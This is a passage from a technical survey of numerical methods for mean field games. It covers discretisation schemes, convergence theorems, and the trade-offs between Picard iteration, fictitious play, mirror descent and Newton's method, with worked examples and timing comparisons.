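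The Lasry–Lions uniqueness proof carries over too, with sums in place of integrals. Take two solutions of the discrete equations with the same starting density and the same final cost, and mark the second one with a tilde. The HJB equation at step n contains Mⁿ⁺¹ and the Fokker–Planck equation contains Uⁿ. With this choice the time differences cancel as the derivatives did, and the transpose makes the noise terms cancel. What remains is

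Σ (F(xᵢ, M) − F(xᵢ, M̃))(M − M̃) + ½ Σ (M + M̃)( |a − ã|² + |b − b̃|² ) ≤ 0,

summed over all points and time steps. If F does not decrease with the density, neither sum can be negative, so both are zero. The speeds then agree wherever there are players, and so do the densities and the values. If one discretised the Fokker–Planck equation independently, terms would be left over, and the grid could have several solutions when the game has only one.

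*Two numerical approaches to stationary mean-field games* (2015) uses the same transpose for games without a time variable. *An Adjoint-based Numerical Method for a class of nonlinear Fokker-Planck Equations* extends the idea beyond games to models of traffic and of cells that move toward a chemical.

The drawback is artificial noise. At walking speed v, the one-sided differences spread the crowd like an extra viscosity of about |v|h/2, and the implicit time steps add about v²Δt/2. With h = 0.005, Δt = 0.01 and v = 1, the total is 0.0075, more than seven times a true viscosity of 0.001. Halving both h and Δt halves this total.

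The scheme remains stable in this regime. Achdou and Laurière solve an ergodic game in the square with ν = 0.001 and a crowd cost that depends on a smoothed density, so nothing stops players from piling up. The computed value function has kinks, and the density consists of two narrow spikes at the value function's minima.

### Following the player

*Semi-Lagrangian* schemes follow a player over one time step instead of comparing neighbouring grid points. Without noise, a player at xᵢ who chooses the velocity α reaches xᵢ + αΔt, which usually lies between grid points. The scheme finds the value there by interpolating along a straight line:

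Uᵢⁿ = min over α of [ Iⁿ⁺¹(xᵢ + αΔt) + α²Δt/2 ] + F(xᵢ, mₙ)Δt,

where Iⁿ⁺¹ is the interpolation of Uⁿ⁺¹ and mₙ is the distribution at tₙ.

With h = 0.1 and Δt = 0.1, for example, a player at 0.3 who moves at velocity 1.3 arrives at 0.43. The scheme interpolates the value there as 70% of the value at 0.4 plus 30% of the value at 0.5. The population step uses the same weights, sending 70% of the mass at 0.3 to 0.4 and 30% to 0.5. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the scheme preserves mass and positivity. The slope of the interpolated value function jumps at the grid points, so in the version that Laurière describes, the population step takes its velocities from a slightly smoothed value function.

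To include noise in one dimension, the scheme averages over the two arrival points xᵢ + αΔt ± √(2νΔt). *Newton Methods for Mean Field Games* (Carlini and Zorkot, 2025) uses four such points in two dimensions. The scheme does not require ν to be positive or the noise to act in every direction, so it suits models such as the household model, where noise acts on income but not directly on wealth.

Semi-Lagrangian schemes also spread the crowd less than finite differences do. Splitting the mass between two neighbouring grid points acts like a viscosity of at most h²/(8Δt), or 0.0003 for the grid above, compared with 0.0075 for finite differences. But shorter time steps mean more interpolations, so reducing Δt alone can make the result worse. Carlini and Zorkot derive a consistency error of order Δt + h²/Δt for their scheme. This error measures how far the exact solution is from satisfying the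 discrete equations, and it goes to zero only if h² shrinks faster than Δt.

In one set of experiments, the semi-Lagrangian scheme is more robust at small ν than finite differences, which can become unstable and often require starting from a larger ν and reducing it gradually. At least part of the difficulty comes from solving the discrete equations, since Newton's method with finite differences works much better when a line search adjusts the length of each step.

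### Finite elements

A square grid fits poorly in a station hall with pillars and curved walls. The finite element method instead divides the space into triangles of varying size and represents u and m by functions that are, for instance, linear on each triangle. It requires the equations to hold only after multiplying them by each of these functions and integrating. The triangles can be smaller where the crowd concentrates. *A posteriori* error bounds, calculated from the numerical solution, show where the triangles are too large.

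Much of the recent theory concerns Hamiltonians with kinks, such as H = |p| for players who move without effort up to a speed limit. Where the value function is flat, every permitted velocity is optimal, so the Fokker–Planck equation becomes an *inclusion*, which requires only that the drift be one of the optimal velocities. According to the literature review by Mészáros and Osborne, finite-element methods converge for such games, with known rates, if the Hamiltonian is separable. For smoother Hamiltonians, some methods are *quasi-optimal*, meaning that their error is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest error possible on the same mesh. Other results cover games with several equilibria and bound the error near each stable one.

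### Convergence when there is noise

Achdou, Camilli and Capuzzo-Dolcetta prove that the finite-difference scheme converges to *classical* solutions, which have all the derivatives that appear in the equations. They assume a periodic square, ν > 0, monotone costs, and a Hamiltonian equal to a function of position plus |p|^β with β > 1. For a nonlocal, smoothing crowd cost, they also assume that the starting density is positive everywhere.

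The proof inserts the exact solution into the discrete equations, which it satisfies up to small errors. The calculation used to prove uniqueness then bounds the differences in speed between the exact and computed solutions, weighted by the density, in terms of those errors. Because the exact density stays above a positive constant, the computed slopes approach the true ones as the grid is refined, and so do the densities and values. The theorem gives no convergence rate, although later papers on finite differences do.

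Achdou and Porretta (2015), in *Convergence of a finite difference scheme to weak solutions*, prove that as the grid gets finer, some subsequence of the discrete solutions converges to a *weak* solution. A weak solution satisfies the equations only after they are multiplied by smooth functions and integrated, so it can be much rougher than a classical one. The theorem requires ν > 0, a Hamiltonian that grows at most quadratically, and a crowd cost that is continuous in the density and bounded below, which excludes log m. The proof does not assume that the game has a solution, classical or weak, so it also shows that a weak solution exists.

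If the solution is not unique, different subsequences may approach different equilibria, so a finer grid could give a different answer instead of a more accurate one. If the crowd cost never decreases with density and the Hamiltonian satisfies some further conditions, there is only one weak solution and the whole sequence converges to it.

### Convergence without noise

The estimates above depend on ν > 0, so noise-free games need separate theorems. *A fully-discrete Semi-Lagrangian scheme for a first order mean field game problem* (2012) proved convergence in one space dimension. *A Semi-Lagrangian scheme for a degenerate second order Mean Field Game system* (2014) did the same for noise that may vanish in places. *A Lagrange-Galerkin scheme for first order mean field games systems* (2023) extended the noise-free result to any dimension. A Lagrange–Galerkin scheme represents the density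 by finite-element functions and moves them along the players' paths.

Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions further. *First-Order Mean Field Games with Time-Measurable and $C^{1,1}$ Hamiltonians* (Carlini, Coscetti and Silva, 2026) allows costs that change abruptly and irregularly over time. Sampling such a cost only at the grid times can badly misrepresent it. If a toll applies except during the first minute of every ten, and the grid times all fall in the free minutes, the toll disappears from the computation. A finer grid would fix this example, but not every irregular cost. The scheme therefore uses the average cost over each time step, here 90% of the toll.

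Carlini and colleagues also limit the players' velocities. With a speed limit of 1 and the effort cost |α|²/2, the Hamiltonian has a continuous slope, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at |p| = 1, and earlier convergence proofs relied on that derivative. Their scheme combines a semi-Lagrangian step for the value function with a Lagrange–Galerkin step for the density. Some subsequence of the discrete solutions converges to an equilibrium, and the whole sequence converges if F satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition strictly and G satisfies it too. Both results require bounded, nonlocal crowd costs and a starting distribution with a density that is zero outside a bounded region.

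Mészáros and Osborne cover non-separable Hamiltonians under displacement monotonicity, which keeps the players' paths from crossing. Their method replaces the starting distribution with N points instead of using a grid in space. It follows each point's position and velocity by solving the forward-backward pair of ordinary differential equations with implicit time steps. The method also works when all players start at a single point.

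The discrete equations inherit displacement monotonicity, which makes their solution unique when the time step Δt is small enough. For any time horizon, the error in positions and velocities is at most a constant times the sum of Δt and the error in the starting positions. With N well-chosen points in d dimensions and a starting distribution that is at least partly spread out, the error in the starting positions is of order N^(−1/d). In three dimensions, reducing that error tenfold takes a thousand times as many points.

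## When does solving the two equations in turn converge?

*Picard iteration* solves the discrete HJB and Fokker–Planck equations by alternating between them:

1. Guess the density at all grid points and times, for example the starting density m₀ held constant.
2. With this density fixed, solve the HJB equation backward from T.
3. With the resulting value function fixed, solve the Fokker–Planck equation forward from time 0.
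4. Go back to step 2 with the new density, and stop when neither function changes any more.

Each round takes little computation because it handles one time step at a time. On the grid of 200 by 200 points with 100 time steps, no system has more than 40,000 unknowns, although the whole problem has 8 million. A Fokker–Planck step is a single linear system. An HJB step is nonlinear, but the solution one time step later is a good starting guess, so Newton's method has to solve only about three linear systems. In a one-dimensional test with 200 intervals and 200 time steps, Laurière and Shi needed 30 rounds, or about 24,000 linear systems, each with 201 unknowns and at most three non-zero entries per row.

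### Overshooting and damping

The rounds may not converge. In the fishing game, boats that expect an average effort ā respond with an effort of 1 − c·ā, and the equilibrium is 1/(1 + c). If the expectation is off by e, the response is off by −c·e, so each round multiplies the error by −c.

For c = 2.5 the equilibrium is 0.286. If boats expect 0.3, they fish for 0.25, and the following rounds give 0.375, 0.063 and 0.844. The best response to 0.844 would be negative, so all boats stay in port. From then on, the boats alternate between all fishing for 1 and all staying in port.

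*Damping* moves the expectation only a fraction ω of the way to the response:

new ā = (1 − ω)·ā + ω·(1 − c·ā).

With damping, each round multiplies the error by 1 − ω(1 + c). For c = 2.5 and ω = 0.4 this factor is −0.4, and an expectation of 0.3 changes to 0.28, 0.288 and 0.2848 over three rounds. The iteration converges for any positive ω below 2/(1 + c), which is about 0.571 here. Setting ω to 1/(1 + c) would reach the equilibrium in one round, but this requires knowing c.

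### The spectral radius of one round

In the full system, the error is a vector with one entry for each grid point and time. Near a solution, one round multiplies a small error in the density by a matrix J. J combines the effect of the density on the value function, through the linearised HJB equation, with the effect of the value function on the density, through the linearised Fokker–Planck equation. The *spectral radius* of J is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Li, Fan and Ying (2020), in *A Simple Multiscale Method for Mean Field Games*, prove that Picard iteration converges from any guess close enough to the solution if the spectral radius is below 1. The error then eventually shrinks by a factor equal to the spectral radius each round. Starting with a guess for u instead of m gives the same factor. In the fishing game, J is the single number −c.

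Damping turns each eigenvalue λ into 1 − ω + ωλ. Li and colleagues state their result on damping for a spectral radius below 1, where no damping is needed, but their calculation supports a more useful one. Some ω > 0 gives local convergence exactly when every eigenvalue has a real part below 1, and ω must then satisfy

ω < 2(1 − Re λ)/|1 − λ|² for every eigenvalue λ.

The Lasry–Lions condition guarantees that such an ω exists if the Hamiltonian is separable and the crowd does not affect the motion. For a fixed strategy, a player's expected cost is the cost of effort plus a linear function of the crowd costs. The lowest cost over all strategies is therefore a concave function of the crowd costs, and its derivative is the density. A small change δf in the crowd costs then changes the density by −S·δf, where S is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If a change δm in the density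 changes the crowd costs by K·δm, then J = −SK. The Lasry–Lions condition makes the product of δm and K·δm non-negative, so no eigenvalue of −SK has a positive real part.

When players want to be where the others are, J can have a real eigenvalue above 1 at an equilibrium, and then no amount of damping makes the iteration converge to that equilibrium. Guo and Laurière show this for players who choose between two actions and prefer the more popular one. The two-state game with three equilibria behaves the same way. For T = 2 and a balanced start, an expected lead of 0.01 produces an actual lead of 0.039, then 0.139, and after eight rounds the iteration is within 0.001 of the equilibrium at 0.866. Damping slows this down but cannot make the iteration settle at the equilibrium with no majority. Finding one equilibrium in such a game therefore does not show how many there are.

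### Strong coupling, long horizons and low viscosity

A small change in the crowd has a larger effect when the costs react strongly to the crowd or when players have more time to respond. Suppose each player pays c·x·Mₜ per unit of time, where Mₜ is the average position, plus the usual cost of effort. The slope of the value function at time t is then c times the integral of M from t to T. Integrating the resulting speeds gives the new average position. The eigenvalue of J with the largest absolute value is

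λ = −4cT²/π².

The horizon appears squared because errors accumulate twice, first in the value function and then in the positions. With c = 1 and T = 1, λ is −0.41 and the undamped iteration converges. With T = 5, λ is −10.1 and ω must be below 0.18 for convergence, although the game satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition at every horizon.

For infinite-horizon games with discount factor β, *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria via Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for convergence. The condition requires a sum to be below 1, and one of its terms contains the factor 1/(1 − β), which grows tenfold when β rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

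Low viscosity makes players' responses more abrupt. In the earlier example with two exits, suppose the cost of one exit falls by 0.004. A player halfway between the exits, who was standing still, walks toward that exit at speed 0.01 if ν = 0.1, and at 0.76 if ν = 0.001. A tiny error in the predicted crowd can therefore send many players in the wrong direction.

Li and colleagues had to reduce ω from 0.5 to 0.05 as they lowered ν from 0.2 to 0.02 in a one-dimensional game. In a game where players move from the centre of a square toward two attractive spots, Laurière and Shi report the following on a grid of 128 by 128 points:

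| ν | ω that worked | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 19 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 51 |
| 0.003 | none down to 0.05 | – |

On a grid of 16 by 16 points the iteration still converged at ν = 0.0001, probably because the coarse grid adds a lot of artificial noise. The damped iteration failed at ν = 0.003, but it should converge there with a small enough ω and a good starting guess, because the crowd cost in this game rises with the density. The code started every attempt from a rough guess and gave up after ten rounds without improvement.

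Sudden changes over time also require heavy damping. In a model of a traffic light that turns red for part of the horizon, Laurière and Shi's iteration fails with ω = 0.3 and converges in 141 rounds with ω = 0.1.

The spectral radius determines convergence only close to the solution, so the starting guess matters too. Li and colleagues solve the game on a coarse grid and interpolate the result as the starting guess for the next finer one. In one test with 1,024 grid points and 1,024 time steps, the undamped iteration failed when started from a density constant in time, but converged in a few rounds from the interpolated guess.

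### How to tell whether the iteration has finished

Many programs stop when u and m change little from one round to the next. With damping, the change is only ω times the gap between the guess and the response to it. If ω = 0.001 and the boats expect nobody to fish, the best response is 1, but the expectation moves by only 0.001 in the next round. Laurière and Shi also stop their Picard iteration when the changes are small. Before they continue with Newton's method, they solve the equations again at the same viscosity, because small changes do not guarantee that the equations hold accurately.

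A better test is *exploitability*, the amount that one player could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps using the proposed strategy φ:

Expl(φ) = J(φ; φ) − min over φ′ of J(φ′; φ).

It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when φ is an equilibrium. In the fishing game with c = 2.5, if all boats fish for 0.3, the best response is 0.25 and the exploitability is ½ · 0.05² = 0.00125. Computing it in the full system takes one Fokker–Planck solve, for the crowd that φ generates, and one HJB solve against that crowd. If u is the resulting value function and the effort cost is |α|²/2, the verification formula gives

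Expl(φ) = ½ E ∫₀ᵀ |φ(t, Xₜ) + Du(t, Xₜ)|² dt,

where X is the path of a player who uses φ.

Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, point out that exploitability scales with the costs. Measuring costs in cents instead of euros makes it a hundred times larger, so it needs to be compared with a reference value, such as the exploitability of the initial strategy. They prefer exploitability to a related measure that counts every possible starting state and time, because that measure gives too much weight to states that players rarely reach.

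Low exploitability means that nobody can gain much by deviating, but the strategy may still be far from an equilibrium. If the best response in the fishing game were 1 + 0.99·ā, the equilibrium would be 100. At ā = 90, the best response would be 90.1 and the exploitability would be only 0.005.

### Responding to the average of the past

*Fictitious play* replaces the fixed ω with a step that shrinks over time. In each round, players respond to the average of all the distributions so far, m̄ₖ, and the new distribution mₖ₊₁ then joins the average:

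m̄ₖ₊₁ = m̄ₖ + (mₖ₊₁ − m̄ₖ)/(k + 1).

Fictitious play is damping with ω = 1/(k + 1). In the fishing game, each round multiplies the error by 1 − (1 + c)/(k + 1), so after many rounds the error shrinks like k^(−(1+c)) or faster. For c = 2.5 and a start near the equilibrium, the error falls to about 0.0005 of its initial size in 10 rounds and to about 10⁻⁷ in 100. Damping with a fixed ω = 0.4 reduces it to about 0.0001 and 10⁻⁴⁰ after the same numbers of rounds. Fictitious play needs no choice of ω and converges for every c > −1, but it can be slow when players are drawn to the crowd. For c = −0.5, each further tenfold reduction in the error takes a hundred times as many rounds.

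*On the convergence rates of generalized conditional gradient method* (Nakamura and Saito, 2026) uses steps of the form k₂/(k + k₁), where k₁ and k₂ are constants. In the fishing game, the error then shrinks like k^(−k₂(1+c)).

Fictitious play also converges when there are ties, whereas iteration with a fixed ω does not. In the hall with two equally distant exits, Picard iteration sends everyone left, then everyone right, and so on. With a fixed ω, the expected share at the left exit keeps oscillating around ½ by up to about ω/2. Under fictitious play, the average share is within 1/(2k) of ½ after k rounds. The solution here is the average, because each single response still sends all players to one exit or is a tie. The corresponding strategy is the average of the past strategies, weighted in each state by how many players were there in each round.

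Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo (2015), in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, introduced fictitious play to mean field games to model how players could reach an equilibrium they cannot compute. For example, commuters predict the traffic from all the days they have experienced, choose their best route, and update their prediction in the evening.

Their theorem is about *potential games*, whose crowd costs are derivatives of a single function of the distribution. Costs have this form exactly when adding a player at x raises the cost at y by as much as adding a player at y raises the cost at x, up to a constant that does not affect behaviour. Crowding costs that depend on the distance between players have this symmetry, but costs from smoke that drifts downwind do not. The theorem also assumes noise, smooth nonlocal costs, a periodic space and a smooth, positive starting density. Under these assumptions,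 every convergent subsequence of the iterates converges to a solution of the MFG system. If the Lasry–Lions condition also holds, the whole sequence converges to the unique solution.

The proof follows a potential Φ, which adds up the effort costs and the potentials of the crowd costs. In round n, Φ changes by at most

−aₙ/(Cn) + C/n²,

where C is a constant and aₙ ≥ 0 measures how far the response still is from the average. The terms C/n² have a finite sum and Φ is bounded below, so the sum of aₙ/n must be finite as well. Since the sum of 1/n is infinite, aₙ cannot stay above any positive number. For games without noise, Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo average over the paths that players take instead of over densities. (In potential games, fictitious play is also a conditional-gradient method, a standard algorithm for optimisation problems.)

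Perrin and colleagues do not need a potential. They assume finitely many states and actions, transitions that do not depend on the crowd, and the Lasry–Lions condition. They also treat the rounds as continuous, so the average moves toward the current best response at the rate 1/t. If the rest of the crowd did not react, this alone would reduce the exploitability at the rate Expl/t. Monotonicity ensures that the crowd's reaction does not make it fall more slowly, so

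d/dt Expl ≤ −Expl/t,

which means that t·Expl never increases and the exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t. They extend the result to games with common noise.

For separate rounds they only conjecture a rate of k^(−1/2). In their experiments, which include a game where people on a beach want to be near a bar but away from the crowd, exploitability fell faster, at close to 1/k, when best responses were exact. In the hall with two exits, the exploitability of the average is also of order 1/k.

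### Evaluating a strategy instead of optimising

*Policy iteration* avoids the nonlinear HJB equation. Given a strategy φₖ, it first computes the crowd mₖ that φₖ generates and then the cost u of continuing to use φₖ against that crowd:

−∂ₜu − νΔu − φₖ·Du = |φₖ|²/2 + F(x, mₖ), with u(T, x) = G(x, mₖ(T)).

This equation is linear in u. The new strategy is φₖ₊₁ = −Du.

If the crowd were fixed, each new strategy would be at least as good as the last. But when everyone changes strategy, the crowd changes too, so this is no longer guaranteed. In the fishing game, which has no future to plan for, policy iteration is the same as Picard iteration and converges only if c is below 1 in absolute value. Guo and Laurière note that convergence proofs need extra conditions, such as monotonicity or smoothed responses. Nakamura and Saito point out that, for games without a potential, the known convergence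 rate requires the crowd cost to have a small coefficient.

*Online mirror descent* also evaluates the current strategy, but it remembers all the earlier evaluations. Let Qₖ(t, x, a) be the expected cost of taking action a now and using the current strategy πₖ afterwards, against the crowd that πₖ generates. The method adds up these costs and makes cheap actions more likely:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ + ηQₖ,

πₖ₊₁(a | t, x) proportional to exp(−Sₖ₊₁(t, x, a)/τ).

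The step size η determines how quickly the strategy changes, and the temperature τ determines how evenly players spread over the actions at a given S.

In the hall with two exits and τ = 1, each round multiplies a small imbalance between the exits by about 1 − η/2. With η = 1 the imbalance halves every round, much faster than under fictitious play. The iteration converges for η below 4, or below 0.4 if the cost of crowding is ten times higher.

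When players choose a number or a path instead of one of finitely many actions, a version of the method moves the strategy against the gradient of its cost. In the fishing game, this update is the same as damping with ω = η. *Learning in anonymous nonatomic games with applications to first-order mean field games* (2017) proves that this version converges with step sizes 1/n in noise-free games whose crowd costs satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition and whose costs are convex in position and speed. With these steps, the error in the fishing game again shrinks like k^(−(1+c)).

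*Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) covers games with finitely many states. For monotone games, the exponential version of online mirror descent converges in continuous time. In discrete rounds, convergence also depends on the step size.

Guo and Laurière compare the methods on a model of a concert room with 15 by 15 cells and 20 time steps, in which players want to be near two spots but avoid crowds. In the runs where random moves displace players half of the time, online mirror descent with η = 0.1 reached an exploitability of 0.00075 after 1,000 rounds, the lowest of any method. Picard iteration kept oscillating at a high exploitability.

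With the crowding cost ten times higher, the same η left a large exploitability. Reducing η to 0.01 lowered it to 0.48, but fictitious play, which has no step size to choose, reached 0.17.

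## What is gained by solving both equations at once?

Picard iteration, fictitious play and online mirror descent all hold the crowd fixed while computing a response to it. Newton's method updates the value function and the density together. Each step takes far more computation, but the method needs only a few steps, and it can find equilibria that Picard iteration cannot reach with any damping.

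The corridor with three grid points shows how it works. Because the total mass is 1, two unknowns describe the whole game: the speed s at which players at the ends walk inward, and the density m at each end. The discrete HJB and Fokker–Planck equations reduce to

s²/2 + 1.3s − 1.2 − 3m = 0,

(1.3 + s)m − 0.46 = 0.

For a wrong guess the left-hand sides are not zero, and their values are the *residuals*. Newton's method approximates both residuals by linear functions near the current guess and chooses the changes δs and δm that make these approximations zero:

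(s + 1.3)·δs − 3·δm = −(HJB residual),

m·δs + (s + 1.3)·δm = −(Fokker–Planck residual).

The iteration starts from s = 2.2, the gap between the final costs, and m = 0.36, the initial density. The residuals there are 3.0 and 0.8, and the first step gives s = 1.232 and m = 0.231. The next two steps give s = 1.013 and s = 1.00004. After the fourth, s differs from its equilibrium value of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

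Near the solution, each error is about a quarter of the square of the previous one. This *quadratic convergence* roughly doubles the number of correct digits with every step. Picard iteration multiplies the error in this game by about −0.11 per round, which adds roughly one correct digit.

### Four blocks of one large matrix

On a full grid, each equation has one residual for every point and time. Newton's method stacks them all and solves

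A_UU·δU + A_UM·δM = −(HJB residuals),

A_MU·δU + A_MM·δM = −(Fokker–Planck residuals),

where δU and δM are the changes in all the values and densities. Each block has a meaning, and a counterpart in the corridor:

- A_UU is the linearised HJB equation. It links the values at each time to those one time step later, so on its own it could be solved backward from T.
- A_MM is the linearised Fokker–Planck equation, which links each density to the one before. If the Hamiltonian is separable, its spatial matrices are the transposes of those in A_UU. In the corridor both blocks are the number s + 1.3.
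- A_UM gives the effect of the crowd on costs. For a local cost F(m) it contains only the entries −F′(m), one per HJB equation. In the corridor it is −3.
- A_MU gives the effect of a change in the values on where players go. It is proportional to the density, because redirecting players matters only where there are some. In the corridor it is m.

If A_UM were zero, one backward sweep and one forward sweep would solve the system. The two off-diagonal blocks together create the loop between crowd and costs. Laurière and Shi show that one round of Picard iteration multiplies a small error in the value function by

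P = A_UU⁻¹ · A_UM · A_MM⁻¹ · A_MU.

At the corridor's equilibrium this is (−3)(0.2)/2.3² ≈ −0.11. Undamped Picard iteration requires the spectral radius of P to be below 1, while Newton's method requires only that 1 is not an eigenvalue of P. If 1 is an eigenvalue, the large matrix has no inverse.

This difference matters when players want to be where the others are. In the two-state game with T = 2 and a balanced start, Picard iteration moves away from the equilibrium in which neither state has a majority, however strong the damping. Newton's method, applied to the gap between the expected and the actual lead, takes an expected lead of 0.01 to −0.0004 and then to 0.0000007.

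*On the quadratic convergence of Newton's method for Mean Field Games* (Camilli and Tang, 2023) proves local quadratic convergence for games with monotone costs, including some in which the crowd affects the players' motion. *Newton iterations and semi-Lagrangian schemes for mean field games of controls* (Zorkot, 2026) does not assume monotonicity. The players react to their neighbours' average velocity Z, for example through the cost |α − λZ|²/2, where a positive λ makes people want to walk with the crowd. The equilibrium must be *stable*, meaning that the linearised equations, with their end conditions, have only the zero solution. A game can have several stable equilibria, and Newton's method converges to each of them from a nearby starting point.

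### Getting close enough to start

These theorems do not cover a poor initial guess. Suppose the final cost at the ends of the corridor is 4.2 instead of 2.2, and the method starts from s = 0 and m = 0.36. The first step gives s = 2 and m = −0.2. The density becomes negative because the linearised equation lets players leave at the rate 0.36·s, as if the density were still 0.36, and so removes more players than there are. In this small game the next step brings the density back to 0.12, near the equilibrium value of 0.153. On a fine grid, though, a negative density can ruin the computation. If F = m², F′ changes sign with m, and a linear system that had exactly one solution may no longer have a unique solution.

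A *line search* shortens the step when the full one does not help enough. Carlini and Zorkot measure progress by a merit function Θ, half the sum of the squared residuals over space and time. They try the step lengths α = 1, ½, ¼ and so on until

Θ(new) ≤ (1 − 2α/3)·Θ(old).

A full step must therefore cut Θ to a third. In their runs, the accepted steps are short at first and reach full length near the solution, which a fixed damping factor could not achieve. But a line search does not prevent negative densities. In the corridor, it accepts the step to a density of −0.2 because the sum of squared residuals falls from 18.3 to 5.3.

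*Continuation* improves the initial guess rather than the step. Most codes do this by gradually lowering the viscosity ν. At a large ν the solution is smooth, and Newton's method usually reaches it from a crude guess, such as the final cost and the initial density held constant in time. That solution becomes the guess for a slightly smaller ν, and the process repeats until ν reaches its target. If Newton's method fails at the new ν, the program tries a smaller reduction. Other parameters work too. Laurière and Shi lowered the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, and Zorkot started some runs with λ = 0.9 from the solution for λ = 0.

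### Linearise first or discretise first?

There are two ways to combine Newton's method with a grid. The first is to discretise the MFG system and then linearise the discrete equations, which gives the exact derivative of the system the computer solves. The second is to linearise the differential equations and then discretise the result, so each step consists of two linear equations that are easy to put on a grid.

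Carlini and Zorkot compared three versions on a one-dimensional game with ν = 0.05 and a horizon of 0.05. With 320 grid points they found:

| | Time steps | Largest error in u | Largest error in m | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Lagrangian, linearised first | about 570 | 0.0045 | 0.0141 | 81 s |
| Finite differences, linearised first | 64 | 0.0191 | 0.0074 | 436 s |
| Finite differences, discretised first | 64 | 0.0177 | 0.0095 | 597 s |

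All three needed seven or eight Newton steps, so the difference in speed comes from how long each Newton step takes. The semi-Lagrangian scheme was faster despite having nine times as many time steps, because it is explicit and doesn't solve a linear system at each one. Its error is smaller in the value function but larger in the density.

The two schemes are not quite directly comparable here because their time steps differ. Zorkot later used the same grid and time steps for both, in a two-dimensional game whose exact solution he had constructed. With 96 points along each axis, the semi-Lagrangian scheme took 127 seconds and the finite-difference scheme took 971. Their errors in u were 0.00024 and 0.00059 respectively, and the errors in the density were similar.

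Whether one discretises or linearises first also affects how fast Newton's method converges near the solution. In a test with ν = 0.4, Carlini and Zorkot estimated the exponent that relates one Newton error to the next, which is 2 for quadratic convergence. They measured 1.66 when they discretised first, and 1.41 and 1.39 when they linearised first. Zorkot found a clearer difference. His solver based on the discrete residuals converged quadratically in the final iterations, while the one that linearised first converged only linearly.

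At ν = 0.02, the semi-Lagrangian version converged in seven steps from the usual starting guess. Both finite-difference versions broke down after a few steps because the density turned negative, but they converged with the line search. In Zorkot's game with λ = 0.9, however, the semi-Lagrangian scheme's density fell to −0.57 from a direct start, and the run failed even with a line search.

He avoids the problem by making the crowd cost and the average velocity the only unknowns in Newton's method. For each guess, the program solves the value function's equation backward in time and the density's equation forward. The density then solves a Fokker–Planck equation, so it stays non-negative and keeps its total mass. This version converged from the direct start in 346 seconds, although it also needed the line search. The ordinary version took 68 seconds when started from the solution for λ = 0.

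### When Picard is faster and when Newton is

Laurière and Shi ran Picard iteration and Newton's method with continuation on the same finite-difference equations. They solved every linear system with SuperLU, a direct solver that factorises the matrix exactly.

In the one-dimensional test, a discounted game with ν = 0.5, 200 intervals and 200 time steps, Picard iteration took 14.6 seconds and Newton's method took 2,008. Each Newton step solved a system with 80,802 unknowns, and many of these solves were wasted during continuation. The program started at ν = 1 and tried to halve it at once, which failed until the current viscosity was already close to the target. Of 35 attempts, 24 failed, and these used 480 of the 533 linear solves. The successful attempts alone took 253 seconds, so Newton's method would have taken about 17 times as long as Picard iteration even without the failures.

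In the traffic-light game, however, where Picard iteration needs heavy damping, Newton's method was faster. The light is red from t = 0.3 to t = 0.7, and crossing on red has a very high cost. With ω = 0.1, Picard iteration took 25.7 seconds at ν = 0.02. Newton's method took 7.6 seconds to go from ν = 0.2 to 0.01 and then to 0.001. The sudden change in cost causes little trouble for continuation, since players already wait for the light in the high-viscosity solution.

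The two-dimensional test is the game with two attractive spots, or wells, in which Picard iteration gets no lower than ν = 0.01 on fine grids. To see why, Laurière and Shi estimated the spectral radius of P in the one-dimensional version, with 100 intervals and 30 time steps. A radius below 1 guarantees that the undamped iteration converges locally, but the iteration loses this convergence as ν goes to zero. Laurière and Shi treat the estimates as evidence of a trend, not as exact thresholds, and did not compute the radius in two dimensions.

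Newton's method reached ν = 0.0001 on the 128 by 128 grid, but it took 46,410 seconds, almost 13 hours. It spent 62% of that time getting down to ν = 0.01, where Picard iteration works and is much cheaper. Their hybrid method uses this:

1. Run Picard iteration at smaller and smaller ν, with more damping when needed, until it fails.
2. Take the last solution that converged and apply Newton's method at the same ν, to reduce the residuals properly.
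3. Continue with Newton's method down to the target.

| ν reached | Newton alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,033 s | 39 s |
| 0.1 | 18,172 s | 160 s |
| 0.01 | 28,672 s | 2,809 s |
| 0.001 | 38,453 s | 12,923 s |
| 0.0001 | 46,410 s | 19,564 s |

The hybrid's 2,809 seconds at ν = 0.01 include 423 seconds of failed Picard attempts at the next viscosity and 1,165 seconds for a single Newton step. After that, the two methods do nearly the same work.

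The results at the smallest viscosities in this test are better evidence about the solvers than about the game. The square has sides of length 5, so h = 0.039 and Δt = 0.1. For players who walk at speed 1, the formula for upwind schemes with implicit time steps gives an artificial viscosity of about 0.07, which is 700 times the target value of 0.0001. Showing how the crowd behaves at the target viscosity would require a far finer grid, on which the direct solver would be too slow.

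### What depends on the linear solver

A direct solver factors a sparse matrix into two triangular matrices, which can have many more non-zero entries than the original. For a grid of 50 by 50 points and ten time steps, Laurière and Shi's Newton matrix has 455,000 non-zero entries. Its factors have 129 million, and computing them took 312 seconds. Such factorisations took up nearly all of the 13 hours above.

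The choice of linear solver strongly affects the running times but has little effect on the number of Newton steps, the failed continuation attempts or the damping that Picard iteration needs. If Newton's linear systems could be solved ten times faster and Picard iteration did not speed up, Newton alone would take about 4,640 seconds in the two-well game and the hybrid about 3,440. If they could be solved a hundred times faster, Newton alone would be faster than the hybrid, which would still spend 1,644 seconds on Picard iteration. Better solvers could speed up Picard iteration as well, since a single system on a 200 by 200 grid took 2.7 seconds with SuperLU.

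Memory limits the direct approach even more when costs are nonlocal, because the block A_UM is then no longer sparse. In Laurière and Shi's congestion game, where players react to the density averaged over much of the space, storing this block alone would take more than 250 gigabytes with 200 by 200 points and 20 time steps. Picard iteration never forms the block. It computes the averaged density with the fast Fourier transform, and it solved the game with ω = 0.2.

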